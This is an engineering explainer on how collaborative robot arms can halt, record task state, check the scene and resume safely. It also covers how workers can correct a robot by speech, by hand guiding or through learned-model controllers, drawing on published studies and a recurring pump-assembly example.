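While an arm is halted, the person beside it usually keeps working. They may fit a bolt, slide a pump aside or take a part out of the gripper. The arm can continue safely only if its software detects such changes before the arm moves again.

### From halt to continue

A designer can build a halt as a sequence of six steps:

1. Bring the arm to a state it can hold, with its motors still powered.
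2. Record the task state at that moment.
3. Show the worker which steps are done, which are pending and what the arm is holding.
4. Wait for a command, however long that takes.
5. When the worker says "continue", check the scene again.
6. Resume if nothing relevant has changed. Otherwise, make a new plan and show it to the worker before the arm moves.

The check has to come after the "continue" command because the worker may move things until the last moment, and an earlier check could miss those changes.

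The best state for a halted arm to hold depends on what it was doing. In Brenter's takeover study, the robot's program had states for returning a held Lego brick to storage, moving to a home position, waiting there and resuming. That suits a brick the worker no longer wants, but doing the same with the bracket would pull it away from the worker's hands.

Brenter wrote the program as a finite-state machine, a fixed set of states with permitted transitions between them. The thesis had reviewed four families of planning methods and found none designed for a person who deliberately interrupts the robot mid-action. A state machine is easy to inspect, but its designer has to foresee every situation in which an interruption can occur.

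### What to record

The record has to cover more than the line the program had reached:

| What to record | In the pump example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The step and its progress | Holding the bracket, no bolts fitted yet | The arm repeats or skips work |
| The object in the gripper | The short bracket | The arm opens its gripper to pick up a part it already has |
| Positions | The arm's joint angles, and the bracket's place relative to the pump | The arm goes to where the pump used to be |
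| Forces | The grip on the bracket and the push against the housing | The arm drops the part or presses too hard |
| Assumed conditions | The pump is in its usual place and the cover is in the tray | The software has nothing to check before resuming |

Some robot software already keeps part of this record. *Towards Plan Transformations for Real-World Pick and Place Tasks* (2018) describes software that adds an entry to a "task tree" for every plan it carries out, including details such as which object the robot was moving. But a log of the robot's actions leaves out anything the person has done. The robot may also be unable to tell whether a bolt is tight, so the worker has to report it.

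How the software stores positions affects whether it can recover from a change. Suppose it records only that the bracket belongs 52 centimetres from the robot's base. If the worker slides the pump 3 centimetres further away, that position is wrong. If the software instead records that the bracket belongs 5 centimetres in front of a mark on the pump, it can find the mark again, now at 60 centimetres instead of 57, and subtract 5 to get the new position of 55 centimetres.

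### Resuming from a breakpoint

The simplest way to resume is to store a breakpoint, the point that the task had reached, and carry on from there. Li, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Real-Time Human-Robot Interaction for a Service Robot*, used this method in a robot that recognised gestures with a depth camera. When a person raised their left hand, the robot suspended its task and stored a breakpoint. The person then lowered the hand and had 3.5 seconds to make another gesture, with one of three results:

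- After a "stop" gesture, the robot erased the breakpoint and reset.
- After a command with a higher priority than the current task, the robot started the new task and updated the breakpoint.
- After a command with a lower priority, the robot carried on with the current task.

The researchers tested interruptions on a wheeled base without an arm. The base either turned on the spot or drove backwards for 4 metres at 0.2 metres per second, and it resumed an interrupted drive from the breakpoint. A breakpoint was enough for this task because the robot only had to drive the rest of a set distance, not find or handle an object that somebody could have moved.

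Two of these rules would cause trouble in the pump job. The "stop" gesture cancels the task, so a worker who used it to pause would lose the task state. A worker who halted the arm and then asked for something less important would set it moving again, perhaps with a hand in its path.

### Checking conditions before each step

Software can also use the current scene to work out where to resume. *Human-Aware Reactive Task Planning of Sequential Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (Ma, Duan and colleagues, 2025) divides each step into three phases, in which the arm approaches a part, manipulates it and leaves. The software tracks three distances: from the arm to the part, from the part to its target, and from the arm to its home position. A phase can start only when the previous one is complete. A step can start only if its part is not yet at the target and the step before it is complete.

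After a person intervenes, the software checks four conditions and looks up what the arm should do next:

| Interrupted step | Is the arm holding the part? | Is the person holding it? | Does an earlier step need redoing? | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished | No | Either | No | Approaches the part |
| Unfinished | Yes | No | No | Carries on |
| Unfinished | Yes | Yes | No | Lets go and leaves |
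| Finished | Either | Either | No | Leaves |
| Either | Yes | Either | Yes | Puts the part back where it picked it up, then redoes the earlier step |
| Either | No | Either | Yes | Leaves, then redoes the earlier step |

One test shows why the last condition is necessary. An arm was about to place a block across two others when a person moved one of the lower blocks aside. With all four conditions, the arm put its block back, returned the lower block to its place and then repeated the interrupted step. Without the check on earlier steps, the arm carried on as planned, and its block fell.

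The rule for shared parts would be dangerous in the pump job. If the arm and the person are both holding an unfinished part, the arm lets go, on the assumption that the person wants to take over. A worker steadying the bracket with one hand would trigger it, and the arm would release a bracket with no bolts in it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an arm should not release an object too heavy for the person, and suggest considering weight and volume. In joint assembly, the arm should also wait for the worker to confirm that it can let go.

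Anyone reusing the method should also check the published formulas, because they disagree with the table in one case. When a person offers a part to an empty gripper, the arm approaches and takes it according to the table, but leaves according to the formula.

Ma and colleagues demonstrated 17 interactions in three tasks, using one or two arms. These demonstrations show that the rules can produce sensible responses, but not how often they would fail over weeks of work. The method also depends on the robot recognising every relevant object, so the arm may be unable to continue if the worker puts down an unfamiliar part.

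### Repairing part of the plan

Another approach repairs only the part of the plan that a change affects. It often uses a behaviour tree, a branching structure of conditions and actions that the software works through repeatedly while the robot moves. Each branch returns success, failure or "still running", and the software can try another branch if one fails. With the trees in *Towards Blended Reactive Planning and Acting using Behavior Trees* (2016), a robot that drops an object stops and picks it up again without a new plan.

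*Reactive Task and Motion Planning under Temporal Logic Specifications* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2021) combines a behaviour tree with a planner. Each action in the tree has a precondition, such as the block being on the left-hand table. When a person moves an object, the software looks for an action whose precondition matches the new scene. If it finds one, the robot continues from that action. If not, the planner computes a new plan, and the software keeps the branches that the old and new plans share.

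The researchers tested this in a simulation in which an arm moved three blocks and could carry them on a tray. In each trial, the researchers moved, removed or added one object at a random time, and they ran 30 trials for each kind of change. They compared the planner, which saved its earlier calculations for reuse, with the same search method without saved calculations.

| Change | Median number of new plans | Average replanning time per trial | Without saved calculations |
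|---|---|---|---|
| Object moved | 0 | 0.7 s | 33.5 s |
| Object removed | 1 | 0.1 s | 52.6 s |
| Object added | 1 | 20.6 s | 89.6 s |

The arm completed the task in every trial. The first plan took about 68 seconds to compute, so planning from scratch after each interruption would leave a worker waiting for more than a minute. Even with saved calculations, adding an object could make the worker wait 20 seconds.

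Preconditions can be too strict or too loose. If the whole scene has to match, moving an unrelated tool triggers a new plan. Li, Park and colleagues also tried looser preconditions that covered only the object, its starting place and its destination, and the software had to change the tree less often. In shared work, the designer would have to add conditions for anything else that could cause harm, such as a hand between the bracket and the housing.

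The results also depend on the assumption that the robot always observes the objects correctly. Its plans record only which region an object is in, so a pump that moves 3 centimetres could still count as in the same place. If an action can't be interrupted, the software waits for it to finish before changing that part of the tree, so the halt has to work independently of the tree.

Pashangpour and colleagues built a planner that replaces the rest of the plan instead of repairing it. The planner receives the new instruction, the camera data and the conversation so far. The researchers list no separate record of completed steps, so the planner would have to infer from the images and the conversation whether, for example, a bolt is tight. A loose bolt may look the same as a tight one. The 23 students who evaluated the robot watched a demonstration and rated its behaviour, so their ratings don't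 show how reliably it resumes a task.

### A manufacturer's procedure

Commercial robots can use simpler methods. Doosan Robotics' *Function of Operator Intervention* gives this procedure for the company's arms:

1. The worker or a connected device sends a signal. The arm pauses and a message appears on the screen.
2. If necessary, the worker switches on hand guiding and moves the arm by hand.
3. The worker ends hand guiding, and the software compares the arm's position with the point where it stopped.
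4. The worker presses a button to move the arm forwards or backwards along its programmed path.
5. The worker presses "Resume", and the program continues from the line where the problem occurred.

After hand guiding, the tool must be within 20 centimetres of the stopping point. The first three joints must be within 10 degrees of their earlier angles, the next two within 30 degrees and the last within 60 degrees. If the arm fails this check, the worker has to guide it closer and try again. The limits are tighter for the joints near the base because turning them moves the tool further. When the arm is stretched out to one metre, a 10-degree turn at the base moves the tool about 17 centimetres.

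Moving the arm back along its path is useful when a fault has left a gap in the work. After a welding fault such as a stuck wire, a worker could clear the wire, move the arm back a little and weld the missed section.

This procedure relies on a breakpoint and checks the arm's position, but it doesn't check the workpiece. If the worker has knocked the workpiece out of place, they have to notice it themselves. The function is also available only during certain types of programmed movement, so it probably wouldn't cover an arm standing still to hold a bracket.

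Doosan Robotics also provides an output signal that stays on while the message is open. An integrator could connect it to a lamp to warn other people that the arm is paused and may move again. The lamp could help prevent accidents in which people mistake a paused machine for one that is out of service.

### Who or what may restart the arm

The rules for restarting depend on why the arm stopped.

| Reason for standing still | What has to happen before the arm moves |
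|---|---|
| Monitored standstill | The person leaves the workspace, and the arm may then continue by itself |
| Halt | The worker gives a "continue" command and the software checks the scene |
| Emergency stop | Someone resets the emergency stop and then gives a separate start command |

A monitored standstill can end automatically because the sensors that detected the person can also detect that they have left. This is safe only if the sensors cover every place where someone could be in danger, including behind the bench, where a worker might crouch to pick up a bolt.

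Waiting for everyone to leave can also stall the work. In one test by Ma and colleagues, a person took over from one of two arms and held an object in place. When the arms paused whenever the camera detected anyone, the task got stuck because the person had to stay to hold the object. The researchers' method lets an arm continue if the person is standing still and not contributing to that arm's task. But a person standing still can move a hand at any moment, so an installation using this method needs safety-rated protection such as force limiting.

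A person has to end an emergency stop because the sensors may not have detected the danger that made someone press the button. Even if the scanner's zone is clear, a finger may still be caught in the gripper. Resetting the button should allow a restart without triggering it. Otherwise, someone who released the button by accident, or without a clear view of the arm, could set the arm moving. A separate start command also gives people another chance to check that everyone is clear.

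After an emergency stop, the software's earlier record may be wrong. The gripper may have dropped the part when it lost power, or someone may have moved the arm to free a trapped hand. The software should therefore check the scene and the gripper from scratch before it proposes a next step.

Several reasons to keep the arm still can apply at once. If a worker halts the arm and then walks away to fetch a bolt, the scanner's zone clears and the monitored standstill can end, but the worker's halt must remain in force. The arm should move only when no safety function is holding it, no halt is active and the scene matches the plan.

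When several people are present, anyone should be able to stop the arm, but restarting it should be more restricted. If one worker stops the arm to reach into the tray, a colleague who sees only an idle robot might press "continue". The rule that only one source may command the robot at a time doesn't prevent this, because it determines which device has control but not which person may use that device.

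Maintenance crews solve a similar problem with lockout, in which a machine stays off until each person has removed their own padlock. A cobot's software could likewise wait to resume until each person who called a halt has released it. If someone goes home without doing so, a supervisor could clear the halt after checking the workspace. The "continue" button should be where whoever presses it can see the whole arm and everyone near it.

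### The pump, halted twice

Suppose the arm has just pressed the short bracket against the pump housing, but the worker hasn't fitted any bolts yet. The worker halts the arm so that it won't let go while they look for a wrench. The software records that the second step is in progress, that the short bracket is in the gripper and that the arm is pushing with a force of 10 newtons. It also records that the mark on the pump is 57 centimetres from the robot's base.

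In the first case, the worker finds the wrench without touching the pump and presses "continue". The camera finds the mark in the same place, and the grip and the push are unchanged, so the arm resumes the second step. That step is holding the bracket, so the arm doesn't visibly move. The screen should show that the halt is over and that the arm is still holding the bracket. Otherwise, the worker may press the button again, and the software must not take the second press to mean that the bolts are in. The arm lets go only when the worker confirms that the bracket is secure, and then fetches the cover.

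In the second case, the worker slides the pump 3 centimetres away from the arm while looking for the wrench, so the bracket in the gripper no longer touches the housing. If the arm resumes from a breakpoint, still set to push with 10 newtons, it will move forward until it touches something, possibly the worker's fingers.

Software that checks the conditions would detect that the push has dropped to zero and that the mark is now at 60 centimetres. The arm already has the bracket, so it doesn't need to repeat the first step. The software calculates the new position and shows the worker the planned movement, with a prompt to keep their hands clear. Once the worker confirms, the arm slowly moves the bracket 3 centimetres forward and holds it against the housing. The software also has to update the fourth step, because the cover must go 3 centimetres further away too.

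The repair would be different if the worker had fitted two of the three bolts before moving the pump. The bracket would have moved with the pump, either dragging the arm with it or slipping in the gripper. If the arm then tried to return to its recorded position, it would pull on the bracket and the pump. A safer response is to keep the arm still and ask the worker whether the two bolts can support the bracket. If the worker says yes, the arm can open its gripper and back away while the worker fits the third bolt.

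## Correcting the task or the motion

An arm can pass every check before it resumes and still fit the wrong bracket because its plan is wrong. The quickest way for the worker to correct the plan is usually to say what should change. If the plan is right but the arm is pressing too lightly or aiming a few millimetres too low, adjusting the motion by hand may work better.

### Spoken corrections, step by step

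A robot that treats every sentence as a new job will mishandle corrections. If the worker says "Fetch the long bracket" and then "Actually, fetch the short bracket", it may fetch both. Thierauf, Thielstrom and colleagues (2022), in *Do this instead*, describe a system that lets people correct their own instructions while a robot is carrying them out. It works in seven steps:

1. Detect an editing term, such as "actually", "no" or "I mean", which signals that the speaker is revising an instruction.
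2. Check that the sentence resembles the speaker's last instruction.
3. Halt the current action.
4. Work out which part of the old instruction the new words replace.
5. Compare the present state of the scene with the new goal.
6. Undo anything that conflicts with the new goal.
7. Plan the remaining actions and carry them out.

The researchers chose eleven editing terms from a collection of problem-solving dialogues between people. Their list omits "instead", which their own examples use, so anyone rebuilding the system should add it. The second step filters out sentences that begin with an editing term but correct nothing, such as "Wait for me to give you the block".

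People often shorten a correction, so the software has to fill in the rest. In one demonstration, a person told a wheeled robot with an arm to retrieve a block from the Alpha desk, and then said, "Actually, use the Beta desk." The software labels each part of an instruction by type. "Beta desk" is a location, so it replaces "Alpha desk", the only location in the old instruction. If the robot is working through a series of actions, the software looks for a match starting with the most recent action and working backwards.

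Replacing one part of an instruction can make another part wrong. If someone says "use the hammer on the screw" and then "actually, use the screwdriver", the action also has to change from striking to turning. Thierauf and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't infer this change. It would also struggle with "No, not that one", which a participant said in the laundry study, because the speaker rejects one object without naming another. In that case, the robot should halt and ask which one the person wants.

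In this sequence, the arm keeps moving until the software has interpreted the correction. As with "stop", it would be safer to halt the arm first, at the editing term, even if that sometimes causes a needless pause when someone says "well" to a colleague.

### Taking the soda off the plate

If a correction arrives late, the robot may have to undo some of its work. Thierauf and colleagues demonstrated this with a robot arm that packs meals on a plate. The software represents the scene as a set of facts, such as on(plate, soda), and a meal as the set of facts that should be true when the packing is done.

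The operator first asked for meal number three, which consists of soda, fries and chicken. The arm had put the soda on the plate when the operator said, "Deliver a meal number one instead." Meal one consists of peaches, cereal and milk. The software then handled the change as follows:

- The present state includes on(plate, soda).
- The new goal has peaches, cereal and milk on the plate, so the soda conflicts with it.
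- The software sets a temporary goal, not(on(plate, soda)), and the planner finds the actions that take the soda off.
- With the soda gone, the planner works out how to add the three new items.

The software undoes only the completed steps that conflict with a correction. In another demonstration, the arm had put peanut butter on the plate for meal two when the operator asked for fries instead of grapes. Both versions of the meal included peanut butter, so the arm left it on the plate and the software changed only the remaining steps.

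In the pump example, the worker says "the short one" while the arm is holding the long bracket. By the same logic, the temporary goal is that the arm no longer holds that bracket. Opening the gripper in mid-air would satisfy this goal, so the designer should specify where a rejected part belongs, for example on(tray, long bracket), and give the planner no action that releases a part anywhere else.

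Undoing also requires the arm to move, perhaps somewhere the worker doesn't expect. A worker who has just asked for the short bracket may already be reaching into the tray when the arm comes back with the long one. A brief read-back, such as "returning the long bracket first", would warn them.

Some actions can't be undone. Thierauf and colleagues point out that a robot can't unbreak an object or take back something it has communicated. Their method assumes that a robot can undo its actions, which is often true of moving and placing objects. In the pump job, the arm could return a bracket to the tray but couldn't fill in a hole it had drilled. Other actions can be undone only with help. If the worker has bolted the long bracket on and the arm has no tool for removing bolts, the planner will find no way to undo the step. The arm should then stay halted and tell the worker what to remove.

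### Do people expect the same correction?

Thierauf and colleagues ran an online survey to find out whether people interpret corrections the way their software does. Thirty native English speakers read short instructions, most followed by a correction, and clicked on a static image to show what they thought the speaker wanted.

| Type of correction | Example | Agreement with the software |
|---|---|---|
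| A different block | "Grab the square block. Actually, try the arch one." | 95% |
| A different tool | "Turn it with the socket. I mean, try the pliers." | 99% |
| A different destination | "Go to the lake. Actually, go to the city." | 97% |
| A different direction | "Move down. Move up instead." | 79% |

Overall, 997 of 1,080 choices (92%) matched the software's. The prompts described in the paper add up to only 35 per person, or 1,050 choices, which would make the share 95%. Both figures slightly overstate agreement on corrections, because at least seven of the prompts contained no correction.

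Agreement was lowest for relative movements, perhaps because the instructions have two reasonable readings. Suppose the worker tells the arm to move 5 centimetres left and then says, "Sorry, 5 centimetres right." The arm could undo the first move and end up 5 centimetres to the right of where it started, or it could move right from its new position and return to the start. The software follows the first reading. The researchers could not determine why some participants answered differently. A 5-centimetre difference would put a bracket well away from its bolt holes. Naming a landmark, as in "line it up with the upper hole", avoids the ambiguity.

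The survey tests only whether people and software interpret corrections the same way. Participants had unlimited time and never saw a moving robot, so their answers don't show how quickly a robot must respond. They also never saw a half-packed plate, so the survey doesn't show whether people would want the soda removed before the arm did anything else. The software received the same text as the participants. It ran in a simulation that told it which objects were present, and its actions had no effect there. The five demonstrations on real robots show that the method can work with speech and physical objects, but the researchers report no success rates for them.

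Speech recognition errors could be especially harmful when a person is making a correction. If the software misses "actually", the robot treats the correction as an additional instruction and fetches the short bracket after fitting the long one. Short editing terms such as "no" and "oops" may be easy to miss, since the speech software in the RoSA study often cut off or missed short words. A language model could recognise corrections that contain no editing term, but it would still need an accurate transcript.

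### Adding a correction to the robot's own motion

Words are a poor way to control a continuous motion. A worker who watches an arm sand a panel can see where it needs to press harder, but by the time they have said so, the sander has moved on. Shared control lets the worker adjust the motion while the robot carries on. The controller adds the worker's adjustment to what the robot would have done by itself:

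x = xₙ + δ

Here x is the command the controller sends to the arm, xₙ is the robot's plan at that moment, and δ is the worker's correction. Each can include several quantities, such as position, force and tool speed. If the plan is to press with 10 newtons and the worker turns a knob that adds 4, the arm presses with 14. When the worker lets go, a spring-loaded knob returns to the centre, δ falls to zero, and the arm presses with 10 newtons again. The robot follows its planned path throughout, unless the correction changes the path.

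Hagenow, Senft and colleagues (2021), in *Informing Real-time Corrections in Corrective Shared Autonomy Through Expert Demonstrations*, used this method to clean marker and paint off a scaled replica of an aircraft fuselage. A robot arm held a motorised polishing pad covered with a paper towel soaked in alcohol. Participants corrected it with a handheld knob or a desktop device that moves in three directions, rather than by pushing the arm.

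To decide what the knob should control, the researchers demonstrated the cleaning six times with different amounts of paint. The software averaged the demonstrations to produce the robot's plan, then identified which quantities varied together. In heavily painted areas, the researchers had pressed harder, run the tool faster and moved it along more slowly. This pattern accounted for 86% of the variation, so a single knob adjusted all three quantities. In a second task, the pad had to pass close to a stiffener, a raised strip on the surface. The distance from the strip varied independently of the force, so participants needed the three-way device.

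Nine people from the university tried both tasks. They could also hold down a button to run the robot's path backwards.

| Task | Colour removed by the robot alone | Colour removed with corrections | Usability score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surface, with knob | 77% | 90% | 88.6 |
| Beside the stiffener, with three-way device | 57% | 96% | 88.1 |

Some participants increased the force as the pad approached heavy paint. Others waited to see what was left, then ran the path backwards and pressed harder. All participants made at least one extra pass, which probably explains part of the improvement. A robot that automatically made a second pass would have been a fairer comparison.

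The reverse button moves the pad back to an earlier position but doesn't undo the pad's effect on the surface. This suits cleaning, where the usual fault is removing too little. If a sander has already cut too deep, running it backwards can only make the damage worse.

Corrections can also introduce errors. Two participants drove the pad into the stiffener during practice and ripped the paper towel. Hagenow and colleagues limited the force and speed that a correction could produce, but those limits did not stop a person from steering into an obstacle. Designers should therefore apply safety limits to the combined command, x, not just to the robot's own plan, and should limit position as well as force and speed.

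### What sanding with a robot costs and saves

Konstant, Orr and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of shared control with manual work in *Human–Robot Collaboration With a Corrective Shared Controlled Robot in a Sanding Task*. Twenty people removed paint with an orbital sander, once by hand and once by correcting a robot that held the sander. The researchers also tested the robot without corrections.

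The robot made the work physically easier. Participants reported less discomfort with the robot than with manual sanding: 36.5% less in the hand, 32% in the lower arm, 29.5% in the upper arm, 24% in the front of the shoulder and 17.5% in the back of the shoulder. Electrical measurements showed fatigue in a shoulder muscle and a forearm muscle during manual sanding. The overall workload score was 14.3% higher for manual sanding because of the physical effort, but mental demand was 14% higher with the robot.

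Corrections also improved the result. The corrected robot scored 7.16% higher than the fully automatic one for how evenly it removed the paint, 4.96% higher for how much it removed, and 6.06% higher on the combined score. But a person had to watch the robot and keep adjusting it, so a factory would have to decide whether the better finish was worth a worker's attention.

*Modeling Human Expertise in a Sanding Task* (2026), a later analysis of data from the same experiment, found that participants did better still when they sanded by hand. The main reason to use the robot is therefore to reduce the physical strain on the worker. The participants were university volunteers with an average age of 21 who had received an hour of training, and the manual task lasted ten minutes. Skilled sanders might make better corrections, and the physical benefit might be larger over a full shift, but the experiment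 did not test either possibility.

### Guiding the arm after a failure

Shared control suits an arm that is doing roughly the right thing. If the arm has missed its target, the worker may need to take hold of it and move it there. In *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation*, Huang, Mun and colleagues (2025) built a system that lets a worker do this without pressing a button.

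In their experiment, a person and a robot arm joined four pairs of electrical connectors. The person lined up each pair, and the arm pushed the two halves together. The researchers added small random errors to the arm's aim so that some pushes would fail. The arm couldn't detect these failures, so the person had to notice them, line up the parts again and guide the arm to the right spot.

The software has to distinguish a hand reaching for the arm from one reaching for a connector. It tracks the person's right wrist with two cameras and updates the probability of each possible destination 30 times a second. Suppose the arm and one connector are equally likely at first. If the next movement is four times as likely from someone reaching for the arm as from someone reaching for the connector, the arm's probability rises from 50% to 80%. A second movement of the same kind raises it to about 94%.

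The tracking is hierarchical because the likely destination also indicates what the person wants from the robot. Someone heading for a connector probably wants the arm to carry on with its own work, while someone reaching for the arm probably wants to guide it. The system then works as follows:

1. If the probability that the person wants to guide the arm stays above 90% for more than half a second, the arm stops avoiding the hand and moves towards it.
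2. If the software then finds that the hand is heading somewhere else, with a probability above 80% for more than a second, the arm returns to its own work.
3. If the person touches the arm with a force of more than 20 newtons, the arm yields and follows the hand.
4. When the force stays below 3 newtons for more than 1.5 seconds, the arm takes this as a release and pushes at that spot.

Ten people tried the full system and three simpler ones, with six trials of each. The first simpler system worked by itself and allowed no corrections. The second moved only when the person guided it. The third tracked intentions but lacked the check in the second step.

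| System | Average time | Energy the person used to move the arm | Failed connections left per trial | Perceived safety out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot works by itself | 103 s | Not applicable | 1.84 | 4.1 |
| Person guides throughout | 64 s | 31.8 J | 0 | 4.3 |
| Intention tracking without the check | 171 s | 13.4 J | 0 | 3.4 |
| Intention tracking with the check | 167 s | 8.9 J | 0 | 3.7 |

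Compared with guiding the arm by hand throughout, the full system reduced the physical energy the person used by 72% but took 2.6 times as long. A factory that cares mainly about speed would do better with hand guidance alone, at least for a job this short. Participants gave the full system the highest ratings for satisfaction and trust, and rated it far less physically tiring than hand guidance.

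In 33 of the 57 trials with the full system, the tracker wrongly detected at least once that the person wanted to guide the arm. In trials with at least one false detection, people used an average of 9.3 joules with the check and 20.5 without it, because they less often had to push away an arm that had approached them by mistake. Even so, moving the arm towards a person's hand without being asked is a poor default around sharp parts.

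Perceived safety was highest when the person guided the arm throughout. One participant said, "I felt relatively safe because the robot wasn't moving on its own." The study had only ten participants. The difference between this and the tracking system without the check was statistically significant, but the researchers do not report a significant difference for the full system. The ratings measure how safe people felt, which may differ from how safe they were.

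The automatic push after a release is the riskiest part of the design. Letting go of the arm acts as a "continue" command, so a worker who lets go to straighten a connector has only 1.5 seconds before the arm pushes. A button press would be safer, as it is for other "continue" commands.

Contact is also an unreliable signal in joint assembly. A worker bolting the bracket to the pump could easily push on it with more than 20 newtons. Because the worker's hand is already next to the gripper, the software might treat the push as a request for guidance and let the bracket move. Doosan Robotics' procedure avoids this problem by requiring the worker to switch on hand guiding.

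### By word or by hand

None of these studies compares spoken and physical corrections of the same error. The choice therefore depends on what each can express and what the arm is doing at the time.

| What needs correcting | Better method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The arm has the wrong object | Speech, with pointing if necessary | The software can change the target and plan how to return the wrong part |
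| The steps are in the wrong order | Speech or a screen | A push on the arm can't express an order |
| The arm is slightly off target | Hand guiding | The worker can see and feel the right position |
| The arm presses too hard or too lightly | A knob or similar control | The worker can adjust the force while the motion continues |
| The arm is out of reach | Speech | The worker doesn't have to walk into its path |

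Hand guiding needs extra care when the arm is supporting a part, because pushing the arm could trap fingers between the part and whatever it rests against. The worker should halt the arm and move their other hand clear before switching on hand guiding. A small spoken adjustment such as "two millimetres up" may be safer if the worker needs both hands, provided the arm reads it back and moves slowly.

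Many jobs need both methods. Suppose the worker says "the short one", and the arm returns the long bracket and fetches the right part. It then holds the short bracket 4 millimetres below the bolt holes. The worker switches on hand guiding, lifts the bracket into line and switches hand guiding off. The software has to record the new position relative to the mark on the pump. Otherwise, if the worker halts the arm and says "continue", the arm may move the bracket back down to its originally planned position.

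## Correcting robots that run on learned models

The software in the pump example can store the bracket's new position because it keeps a list of steps and positions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) has no such list, and nothing in it corresponds to "step two, hold the bracket". It produces one short stretch of motion at a time from the latest camera images, the robot's position and the instruction.

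Software can still halt the arm by not sending it the motions the model has produced. To resume, the software runs the model again on the current scene. This may work well if the worker has moved the pump 3 centimetres, because the new images show where the pump is. But they may not show whether a bolt is tight or whether the worker has finished. The model produces no plan that the worker could edit, so to correct the robot, the worker has to change the instruction or adjust the motion directly.

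VLAs can lose track of a task even when nobody interrupts them. *Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated kitchen robot that had to put two pieces of broccoli in a pot and then stir. It began stirring while the second piece was still on the counter. The researchers examined 193 failed attempts by the same VLA, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, and estimate that 19% came from losing track of the order of steps or the progress made, and 24% from choosing the wrong target.

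### How long a correction has to wait

A VLA usually produces its motions in action chunks, each containing the next several actions for the robot to carry out. If a new instruction can take effect only when the current chunk ends, the longest wait is:

t = N/f + t_compute

Here N is the number of actions in a chunk, f is the number of actions the robot carries out per second, and t_compute is the time the model takes to produce the next chunk. If a chunk has 50 actions and the robot carries out 50 per second, a correction may wait up to a second plus the computing time. At 0.25 m/s, the arm travels 25 centimetres in that second. By the earlier estimates, the arm could travel 55 centimetres after a spoken "stop" instead of 30 if the command had to wait for the end of the chunk, even without the computing time.

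Some robots use longer chunks. In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) report a chunk length of 50 actions for a two-armed robot that carries out 30 actions per second, so a chunk run to the end lasts about 1.7 seconds. For the delicate part of plugging in a phone charger, they used chunks of 10 actions, which last a third of a second.

The simplest remedy is to use shorter chunks, but the model then has to run more often. Another is to cut a chunk short when something changes. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) mention one system that replans when the camera images deviate from what it expected, and another with a learned component that corrects the chunk. A designer who used the first system would need to add a trigger for spoken corrections, because a worker's words don't change the camera images.

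A "stop" command should take effect without waiting for the model. Ordinary control software can discard the remaining actions as soon as it recognises the word. Safety-rated stops operate at a lower level of control than the model, so the length of an action chunk doesn't delay them.

### A language model above the motion model

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) puts a second model above the VLA to interpret what people say. This upper model takes in the camera images and the person's request and produces a short command, such as "pick up one piece of lettuce", which the VLA turns into motion. The upper model runs again every second, and immediately when the person says something new.

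If someone tells the robot "that's not trash" while it is clearing a table, the upper model can use the images to identify what "that" refers to. In one trial, the robot then put a bowl back down. After an instruction such as "leave it alone", the person can signal that the robot may return to its previous command, and this signal works as a continue command. Rerunning the upper model immediately shortens the wait for a new command, but the arm changes course only when the VLA acts on that command.

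The researchers trained the upper model on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. They divided the recordings into short skills, mostly lasting one to three seconds, and used another model to generate requests and interruptions that could have led to each skill. Without this generated dialogue, the upper model ignored corrections such as "this is not trash".

The tests covered clearing a table, making a sandwich and collecting groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. An evaluator who didn't know which method was running judged whether each command from the upper model matched the person's request and the scene. *Hi Robot* scored more than 40% higher on average than GPT-4o, a larger general-purpose model used as the upper model. GPT-4o sometimes commanded the robot to pick up a new object while its gripper was full. A VLA without an upper model did not react to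 corrections during the task.

When a human expert typed the commands in place of the upper model, the VLA carried them out with almost no errors. Most of the remaining failures therefore came from the upper model choosing the wrong command. The scores measure whether the robot chose the right action but not how soon it changed course.

The comparison with GPT-4o is also dated. Shen and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, a much newer general-purpose model, to supervise VLAs, and it improved the VLAs' results without being trained for the tasks. However, Stoyanchev and colleagues found that smaller language models often produced the wrong plan when an instruction came partway through a task.

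### Which failures one sentence can fix

Kwon and colleagues asked which VLA failures a person could correct with a single sentence. They took two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, that had been trained on other tasks from a simulated household benchmark, and ran them on 90 tasks outside that training set. One annotator sorted the failures into four types. The percentages count instructions with at least one failure, and the pump examples are added for comparison.

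| Type of failure | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | In the pump job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads a relative position, such as "the middle bowl" | 47% | 50% | Takes the wrong bracket when told "the left one" |
| Picks the wrong object, although the instruction names it directly | 25% | 22% | Takes the long bracket when told "the short bracket" |
| Reaches the right target but moves too far, too little, too hard or too weakly | 23% | 22% | Holds the bracket 4 millimetres too low |
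| Completes the first part and abandons the second | 5% | 7% | Fetches the bracket but never the cover |

Their method can correct only the third type, because it changes the size and direction of a movement and leaves the target and plan alone. It works as follows:

1. A person watches a failed attempt and writes a sentence, such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds."
2. GPT-5 mini, a small language model, extracts the direction, the size and the time window.
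3. During that window on the next attempt, the software adds a small adjustment to each of the VLA's actions. The adjustment grows to a peak and then fades.
4. The VLA completes the rest of the task by itself.

The correction is added as in shared control, x = xₙ + δ, but δ comes from a stored sentence instead of a knob. The word "more" sets the peak at 50% to 80% of the largest step the controller allows. Because the software changes individual actions, a live version could in principle adjust a chunk the robot is already carrying out. The researchers tested only corrections that people wrote after a failure.

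The researchers created a recurring error on a real arm by moving the robot's base. With familiar objects, the arm succeeded in 10 of 30 pick-and-place trials in each of two conditions. One correction for each failing set of ten trials raised both results to 30 of 30. With a new object, successes rose from 2 to 24 of 30. The arm failed every trial of folding a shirt and stacking boxes, with or without a correction, because the vision-language-action (VLA) model never got beyond the first step.

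The results were more modest in simulation, where corrections recovered 65 of 139 failures on tasks the VLA had been prepared for and 33 of 328 on new ones. Some of these recoveries may be due to chance, since the researchers did not test retrying without a correction.

The simulation also applied corrections only to attempts that had already failed. When the researchers applied one correction to all 50 attempts at putting a mug in a microwave, it fixed 5 of the 9 failures but caused 8 of the 41 successes to fail. A stored correction therefore helps when the same error happens nearly every time, as it did after the base moved, but can do harm when the error is occasional.

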